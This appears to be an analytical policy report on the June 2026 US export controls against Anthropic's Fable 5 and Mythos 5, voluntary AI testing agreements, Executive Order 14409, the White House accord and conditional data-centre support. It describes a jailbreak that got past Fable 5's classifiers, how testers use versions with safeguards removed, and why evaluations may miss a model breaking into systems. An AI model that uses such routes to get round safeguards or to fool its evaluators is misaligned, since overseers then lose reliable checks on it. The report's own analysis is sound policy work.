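Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and block those that look like hacking.

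On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

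An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Some law firms later described the 90 minutes as the time allowed by the written order, but on Axios' account the deadline came in the phone call and would have passed at 2:30 p.m. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and had to obey it immediately, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company's two public statements do not mention the 90 minutes.

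The order was an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Dario Amodei. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving access to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report.

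Formally, Americans could still use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic's staff then met officials almost daily and trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because the government could name everyone who would have it.

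Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. S&P Global called this a partial reversal, but Lutnick wrote on X that neither model needed a licence any longer (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The withdrawal was conditional. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but gave no criteria for judging either. Spencer Fane's lawyers represented a company that sued over the June order, so they had reason to stress that the matter was unsettled.

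### Whether the jailbreak justified the order

In the June letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Freifeld's Reuters report. He did not explain what had created the risk. Anthropic had to infer from conversations that officials were worried about the jailbreak, of which it had received only verbal evidence.

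David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic replied that the technique mostly consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws.

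On 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. However, the company reported that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and a rival, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing the company. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask.

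The government could reply that the particular flaws matter less than someone getting past the filter. If a trick unlocks a harmless task today, a similar trick might unlock a dangerous one tomorrow. Anthropic has a partial answer. It says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past the filter still reaches only harmless material. On this account, Amazon's researchers got only into that safety margin. That is plausible, but it shows only that this jailbreak was minor, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a serious one.

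Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, does such evaluations. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. A strong safeguard can still have a gap that worries officials, but the department has not published evidence that this gap exposed capabilities weaker models lack.

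The dispute ended with a new classifier for Fable 5. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding. The fix therefore makes the model somewhat less useful to customers, and if Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, it adds little security.

### Whether using a model is an export

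Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

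Neither provision obviously covers a ban on every foreigner. A Canadian programmer in Toronto, for example, has no evident link to Chinese military intelligence. The government might answer that it has to restrict both Chinese agents and Canadian programmers because it cannot tell them apart when an agent uses a false identity, but the same agent could pretend to be American, and the order left Americans free to use the models.

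Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they say section 4817 requires (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later answered that "is informed" letters do not need full interagency review. That fits section 744.22, but it does not explain how the department could skip the steps attached to section 4817.

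The hardest question is what Anthropic exports when someone in Toronto types a prompt into Fable 5. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes between the possible answers.

- The model's weights are the easiest thing to treat as controlled technology, because anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix a jailbreak.
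- The model's outputs might be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to build or use a controlled product. Working attack code might qualify, but a summary of a meeting wouldn't.
- Access to the running model is the broadest possibility and the one closest to what Lutnick restricted.

BIS's past positions count against treating access as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology is not a "release" because it does not reveal the technology. *Harvard Law Review* draws a comparison with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled engineer can use it to reconstruct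 something like the source code.

The government's best reply is that access does transfer technology if a rival can copy much of a model's ability by questioning it. This is called distillation, and it means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this with Claude. But distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so it would justify limits on heavy users and suspicious accounts much better than a ban on someone who asks Fable 5 ten questions a day.

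In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that BIS does not already have that power. The bill supports that reading but does not prove it, since legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about existing law.

Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. But he doubts that remote use is an export, and he thinks a blanket ban depends on proving that Anthropic's filters do not work. *Harvard Law Review* similarly calls it a considerable stretch to treat a user's exchange with the model as a release of its technology. The order probably had a strong legal basis for foreign employees who handled the weights but a weak one for ordinary users, who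 were almost everyone it affected.

BIS could have avoided some of this. Mayer Brown points out that the agency could publish a technical threshold in 0Y521, a holding category of its control list. Every developer would then know which models need a licence, although BIS would still have to show that remote access counts as an export.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case and publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

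Legion argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, and that Fable 5 and its outputs are "informational materials", which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects from control. The second argument looks weaker, because neither provision Lutnick relied on comes from that statute.

The complaint called the harm to Legion "immediate, irreparable, and existential", which is hard to accept in full. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models. A software company can fall behind competitors that have a better tool, but every other customer lost access to Fable 5 at the same time.

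Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, gave a better reason for suing. He asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court answered his question.

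Anthropic might not have done better by suing. The export controls lasted 18 days, and in March Judge Lin took 17 days to grant the company a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon. The law firm HSF Kramer suggests that companies in Anthropic's position may get a faster result by negotiating. That is sensible advice for one company, but if every company follows it, the courts will never decide whether the orders are legal.

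### Controls on chips and Chinese technology

Two other measures from autumn 2026 define more narrowly what is being exported. The Commerce Department's interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips abroad took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a November note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

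Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents most of its capacity to a Chinese AI developer. Its chips need a licence under the rule, whereas identical chips that serve only Malaysian hospitals would not need one on that ground. The chips need a licence because of the developer's remote use, but the licence covers the chips themselves, physical products that BIS clearly has the power to control. The department therefore doesn't have to show that remote use is itself an export, as it would have had to in defending the Anthropic letter.

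The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. In November the *Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to chips abroad. That is a worst case, since the rule requires licences and is not an outright ban. Moonshot may also find other chips.

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to an AsiaOne report that month, the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A bank in Jakarta could therefore use a restricted Chinese model through the developer's website without a licence, but the developer would need one to install the model on the bank's servers.

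The draft also exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for other open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until it issues a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

China has commercial reasons to leave these gaps open. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. Strict licensing of open models would put that influence at risk.

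President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included export controls on model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

| Measure | What counts as exported | Whose use it limits | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Access to the running model | Every foreign person, including staff | Anthropic's other models and its rivals' models |
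| Chip access rule, November 2026 | The chip, depending on whose work it does | Chinese companies that rent computing power | Data centres that supply little computing power to Chinese companies |
| China's draft list, October 2026 | The technology, including a model deployed abroad | Foreign recipients of the technology | Websites, apps, programming interfaces and technology already public |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chips and model weights | Foreign recipients of either | Use of a model that stays on its developer's servers |

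The right definition depends on what a government fears. If it fears that a rival state will run its own copy of a model, controlling the weights makes sense, because nobody can recall a copy once it is abroad. Controlling chips makes sense if it fears that a rival will train a comparable model. A developer that keeps the weights can watch how customers use the model and cut off those who misuse it, which is a good reason for China's exemption.

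Only a control on access can address the immediate risk that someone will use a model's answers in a cyberattack. But nationality is a poor way to tell dangerous users from safe ones. Controls based on identity checks, the kind of task and the customer's record would fit the risk much better. Anthropic was already applying something like this when it limited Mythos 5 to selected partners.

### A control on users as a restriction on the developer

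The June letter was formally about foreign users, and Anthropic could still sell to Americans, but in practice the company lost every customer for both models. The legal duty fell entirely on Anthropic, which had to apply for the licences and would have faced the penalties. Foreigners who used Fable 5 had received no order.

The burden an export control places on a developer depends on how many users the control covers and how easily the developer can separate them from the rest. When BIS tells a chipmaker that it needs a licence to sell to one Chinese company, the chipmaker loses one buyer and keeps selling to the others. Anthropic had to separate foreigners from Americans within hours, for a product that it said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

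Tech Policy Press suggests that the full shutdown may also have served a political purpose by making the order look as drastic as possible. Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving American companies that promised to exclude their foreign staff, but a firm with 10,000 employees, 500 of them foreign, would have created 500 chances of a breach, with criminal penalties for Anthropic. A complete shutdown looks like ordinary legal caution for the first few days. It is less clear whether Anthropic could have restored service to some American customers in the second week, though the question became less important when the letter of 26 June covered the approved organisations' foreign employees.

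Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer, presumably to comply with the order. If the company builds a working nationality check, the government could impose the same ban again without cutting off Americans' access to a model. The ban would then do Anthropic less harm, but it would also be easier to impose, because fewer American customers would complain.

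The letter also put pressure on developers that had not received it. An administration official told Axios that no other model was as capable as Mythos, but that anything at its level or above would have to go through the administration. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in Trump's June order on voluntary testing.

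### What the order cost customers and allies

Foreign customers learned that they could lose an American model overnight, with no notice and no one to appeal to. According to The Next Web, Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models. Anthropic says the institute had helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5 before its release. The order therefore stopped an allied government's experts from looking for the kind of jailbreak that had prompted it.

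Some of Anthropic's competitors tried to use the episode to win customers. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and Palantir urged customers to use open models they could run themselves, as Lawfare describes. RUSI links the cut-off to a wider push for "AI sovereignty", including European Commission proposals and a British industrial project to build a national frontier model. The June order probably made these plans easier to defend, but it cannot have started them, because plans on this scale take longer than a few days to prepare.

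Lawfare argues that the lost trust will be difficult to rebuild. That may be right, but advertisements show only that competitors saw an opportunity. Better evidence would be the share of foreign companies that moved work away from American models or began paying for a second supplier after June. Anthropic's revenue growth in the following quarter doesn't settle the question, because total revenue combines American and foreign customers and could hide losses abroad.

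The security benefit was probably small. Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries, according to Axios, so the order added protection mainly against people there who had disguised their location. CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that open and foreign models are four to seven months behind the American frontier. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, told the site that this lead is too short to justify the burden on law-abiding defenders.

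Four to seven months could still be valuable if defenders used the time to find and repair flaws before attackers had equally good tools. Anthropic had set up Project Glasswing to give defenders that chance, but the order cut off their access to Mythos 5 for two weeks.

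## Voluntary agreements with the government

In a voluntary agreement, a developer promises something that no law requires, and the agreement sets no penalty if the developer stops. The commitments Anthropic made to get its export controls lifted in June were backed by a threat, so they were the terms of a settlement rather than a voluntary agreement.

US officials have sought voluntary promises by signing testing agreements with individual developers, inviting all developers to join a scheme under an executive order, intervening in a single product launch, and persuading six companies to sign a public accord. These efforts differ mainly in how much the two sides wrote down and how much of it the public can read.

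### The commitments of 2023

The Biden administration secured voluntary safety commitments from seven leading AI companies in July 2023. A second group joined that September, according to a White House fact sheet reproduced by Longterm Wiki. The White House announced one more signatory, Apple, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

Biden then tried to make the sharing of safety test results compulsory through a 2023 order, which Trump later revoked, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The Trump administration did keep the voluntary agreements that the testing institute created under Biden had signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Biden's order was never a statute, so this doesn't show that voluntary agreements generally outlast laws.

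Rugaber and colleagues note that companies had already taken or promised some of the steps in the 2026 accord. That suggests that after the 2023 round, either the companies still had work to do or the public did not believe they had done it.

### Testing agreements

The institute that signed the 2024 agreements is now CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

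Under these agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a public model will usually refuse to write attack code, and a tester who gets a refusal learns only that the safeguard worked. This version lets the tester find out what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can be classified.

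CAISI reported in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That is about two a month since August 2024. But the total seems to include tests of models that were already released, so it's hard to tell how often CAISI tested a model early enough to affect its launch.

Either side can change the terms fairly easily. The Trump administration renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson describing the agreements as "ongoing."

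Meta was the last major American developer without an agreement. Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* cites a *New York Times* report of 23 June that the administration had been pressing the company in confidential emails to submit its models for review. Meta told Reuters that it hoped to sign an agreement soon, but it had already released its Muse Spark model in April without one. Other developers had by then been sharing unreleased models with the government for almost two years.

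Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation. The US government can stop its testing even if the institute and the developer both want to continue, as the institute's loss of access to Anthropic's models in June showed.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a broader scheme, open to any developer. Section 3 describes how the scheme should work.

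1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building passes the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
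4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which could be weeks before the public release that news reports often cite. The window need not delay partners' access. If a developer already plans 30 days of its own tests before giving partners access, government testers can work during the same month, but if it plans only ten, a full government review would delay that access by another 20 days.

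An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14; the final version cut the period to 30. Trump had planned to sign the order in May but called it off, saying he worried it would slow American companies in their competition with China, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly phoned to warn him of this risk. The final version also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies consult, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all welcomed the order, and the shorter period probably helps explain why.

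The order bars agencies from using Section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws, including export controls, so developers may still need government permission in some cases.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways the scheme could miss dangerous models. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The threshold is also based only on cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

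The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House invited developers to discuss the tests the next day but did not publicly explain how it would measure models or report the results. OpenAI wanted the Commerce Department's specialists at the centre of the testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). OpenAI already had an agreement with those specialists, which gave it a reason to prefer them.

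On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter available from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups included the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the free-market Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute. They accepted that officials might need to keep some parts secret, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that sharing it only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

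The groups are right about the procedure. It makes sense to keep the benchmark secret, since a published test would show attackers which skills matter and let developers train their models to the questions. It is much harder to justify keeping a small company from knowing how to apply, who will handle its model or how long a decision takes. The groups went too far when they wrote that the framework lets the government deny the public access to a model. The order gives it no such power, although the secrecy makes it hard to check whether officials have added anything like it in practice.

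### The GPT-5.6 launch

*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) reports that OpenAI staggered the launch of its GPT-5.6 models, releasing them only to partners the government had approved. Reddy counts this as evidence that, within weeks of the June order, the government was using its "voluntary" system to shape the release of powerful models.

The timing makes that description doubtful. The agencies did not finish the framework until August, so if the launch came within weeks of the order, OpenAI had no completed framework to join. The arrangement is probably better described as a request about one launch, influenced by the order but made outside any formal process.

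OpenAI might also have limited the release without government pressure. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos Preview model in April, before the order existed. A limited release is therefore poor evidence of such pressure. Government approval of individual partners is better evidence, because companies do not normally ask officials which customers they may serve.

This sort of arrangement gives the company and the government the most flexibility, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to understand. Suppose a regional hospital group wants early access to a model to find security flaws in its own systems, and the government leaves it off the list. The group has no decision to appeal, and it may not know whether OpenAI or an official turned it down. If the company and the government later disagree about what they arranged, they may have little in writing to settle it.

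### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September is public, one page long and much less specific about the government's part. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies commit to four layers of control. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text.

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
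2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord's arrangement looks a lot like financial reporting, in which a company keeps its books, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits the accounts and a board committee oversees the process. But financial auditors work to common standards, and the accord sets none. As Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies are supposed to develop standards together at regular meetings.

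Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that those meetings could create antitrust risk, since plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. A joint standard for audits is easy to defend, but an agreement to release models more slowly would be much harder to defend, even if the reason for it was safety.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Courts cannot enforce it, but general law still applies to companies that sign. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had, a regulator could treat that as deception, as it could for any other product.

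*‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pitched the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. If so, the industry offered these promises willingly. Zuckerberg may have wanted common safety standards, and may also have wanted Congress to feel less need for a law. The signatories accepted only that "over time, it may make sense to codify" the steps. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, responded that Congress would eventually have to legislate, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*.

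The original text set no deadlines, but the six companies agreed to some when they met the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026).

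The deadlines make the accord more useful, but they mostly cover setup. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that hires an auditor on 30 December to start work in the summer will meet its deadline. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so it could probably meet the January deadline by writing down what it already does.

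### What an outsider can check

An outsider can judge whether a voluntary agreement works only by finding out whether the developer did what it promised, whether the resulting tests were any good, and whether the developer acted on the results. Most of the public evidence concerns only whether an agreement exists.

| Form | What an outsider can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | The names of the developers, CAISI's total number of evaluations and anything it chooses to publish | Most findings, and what developers changed because of them |
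| Executive Order 14409 | The text of the order | The benchmark and, as of September, the framework |
| GPT-5.6 launch | That OpenAI limited access | What officials asked for and how they approved partners |
| White House accord | The signed text, the deadlines and any auditor that a company announces | The auditor's instructions and findings, unless the company releases them |

The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 testing agreements did not provide for public transparency. Secrecy can help, because a developer is more likely to hand over an unfinished model with its safeguards removed if it knows that an embarrassing result won't appear in the news. But the public then has to trust both the developer and CAISI, whose leadership has been unstable. According to Axios, the agency's director as of May had replaced someone who was reportedly pushed out after four days.

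Outside auditors would help, but less than the accord's four layers might suggest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators who face potential conflicts of interest and have much less power than the companies they assess. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. An evaluator might run a model through 1,000 simulated office tasks, see no attempt to break into another system, and still learn little about what the model would do with real passwords and a week to work. An honest auditor could confirm that a company runs the tests it says it runs, but this would not show that the model is safe.

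### Whether voluntary schemes become mandatory

Many people who study Executive Order 14409 doubt that it will stay voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form", and Reddy argues that a scheme built this way "was never going to stay voluntary". With the unstated steps filled in, his argument is roughly as follows.

1. The benchmark is classified, so a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government.
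2. The government helps to choose the trusted partners who get early access, so taking part gives a developer a competitive advantage.
3. The government has shown that it will use harsher powers against a developer that resists it.
4. A developer will therefore expect refusal to cost more than taking part.
5. If every developer reasons this way, they will all take part, and the scheme will work much like a legal requirement.

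The first premise is true but matters little. A developer that doesn't want to take part doesn't need to know whether its model is covered, because the order imposes no duty based on coverage. The developer can also make a good guess from its own cyber tests.

The second premise is uncertain because a developer can already pick its own early customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and under the scheme it would have to share that choice with officials. Taking part might reassure customers such as banks and power companies, and federal buyers might favour developers that do. This purchasing pressure is probably a bigger incentive than the partner list. EY's *Executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security"* (2026) makes the similar point that mandatory clearance before release would probably need a new law, except where it applies through procurement.

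The third premise matters most. The best evidence for it is the June export controls on Anthropic, which came within hours of a failed attempt at persuasion. Any developer that gets a polite request from the same officials will remember this. However, Anthropic was one of the two companies that had been sharing models with the government since 2024, and its testing agreement did not protect it. If cooperative companies get export orders too, the reward for cooperating is smaller than Reddy's argument requires.

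Reddy also considers the opposite possibility, that the framework becomes irrelevant because nothing forces developers to come forward. He thinks this is unlikely, but developers have declined before. Meta went without a testing agreement for almost two years after OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch in September, but neither company signed the accord. Microsoft's absence is weak evidence that developers will refuse to deal with the government, because it had agreed to CAISI testing in May. Meta's delay is stronger evidence, but officials began pressing the company once they became alarmed about what frontier models could do.

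How voluntary the scheme is probably depends on the company. A developer with a model near Mythos's level, federal customers and foreign staff has a lot to lose by annoying the government and little to lose by granting 30 days of access, so it will almost certainly agree. A small laboratory that publishes its models openly has less to lose by refusing and may have nobody free to handle a classified review. Foreign developers may have no reason to take part. The scheme could therefore be close to compulsory for a few American companies and have no effect on anyone else, which is a problem for a policy meant to find dangerous models.

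Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Engadget, in *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, that an opaque procedure would let an administration use security as a pretext to block or handicap a model for political reasons. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, thinks voluntary frameworks are not enough and wants the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal could meet both objections. Making the present scheme stricter without publishing its criteria would meet only Aguirre's.

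The pressure also works better for some promises than for others, because officials can penalise a refusal only if they notice it. They know at once whether a developer has given them a model to test. They have much more trouble telling whether an internal safety team has real authority, or whether a board committee reads the auditor's report. If the committee does not discuss compliance in January, the company will have missed only an "aim", and the White House may not find out unless the company tells it.

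## Conditional support: money, computing power, land and public ownership

Under conditional support, a government offers a company money, computing power, land, permits or investment, and the company has to do something in return to get or keep the benefit. By contrast, companies received nothing for signing the White House accord, so a company that breaks it has nothing to give back.

### The four parts

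Conditional support has a benefit, a condition, a way to check whether the recipient has met the condition, and a consequence if it hasn't. For example, in November 2024 the US Commerce Department agreed to pay the chipmaker Intel a grant under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. In return, Intel had to reach project milestones, follow workforce policies and share part of any cash flow above set thresholds. The department could check progress before each payment, and it could withhold money or demand some of it back.

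In a purchase, the government pays for something it will use, whereas the recipient of conditional support normally keeps what the money builds. Some arrangements fall in between, such as an offtake agreement, in which a government promises to buy a plant's output so that the owner can borrow to build the plant. An unconditional subsidy provides a benefit without the other parts of conditional support.

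The effect of any condition depends on what the company would have done without it. Many programmes have entry tests that look like conditions but change very little. Under President Trump's 2025 order on data centres, a project can qualify for help if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million. A company that already planned to spend $2 billion passes without changing its plans.

A government also has more influence before it pays than afterwards. If it pays a grant in instalments, officials can check that the recipient is meeting the conditions before they release each one. If it pays the whole grant at once and the recipient then breaks the conditions, officials have to reclaim the money, possibly in court.

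### Federal land and power

Six days before he left office, President Biden signed the most ambitious American attempt to tie support for AI infrastructure to safety testing. *Executive Order 14141* (2025) told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each for frontier AI data centres, choose companies by 30 June 2025, and aim for full operation by the end of 2027. The order offered no cash, and companies would pay for everything, including the environmental reviews and the market value of the land. In return, they could get large sites near power lines, and agencies were told to try to finish the permits within the year.

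In return, besides buying American-made chips, the companies would have had to accept leases that required them to:

- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, to help it evaluate the models that they built or ran at the site;
- follow government security standards, including standards for protecting model weights;
- give agencies access to those models for national security work, at market rates or better;
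- buy enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour;
- report their investors, and limit the role of any whom officials objected to on security grounds;
- plan to offer spare computing power to start-ups and small firms on equal terms.

The testing term required developers to cooperate with evaluations, but the order didn't say that a model had to pass one before release. It also covered only models that passed through the site, so a developer could have trained its most sensitive model elsewhere. Still, it would have legally required the cooperation that CAISI later had to seek from each developer separately.

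On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration replaced Biden's order with *Executive Order 14318* (2025). The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), objected to Biden's "pages of DEI and climate requirements". That objection explains why Trump dropped the clean power term, but not why he dropped the testing agreement and the security standards, especially as his administration later signed testing agreements with developers.

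Trump's order offers more support with fewer conditions. It lists loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements as options, and opens land held by the Interior, Energy and Defense departments. It sets no terms on testing models, securing weights or giving the government access. It also directs agencies to presume that financial aid worth less than half of a project's cost gives them no substantial control over it, so the aid alone would not normally trigger a federal environmental review.

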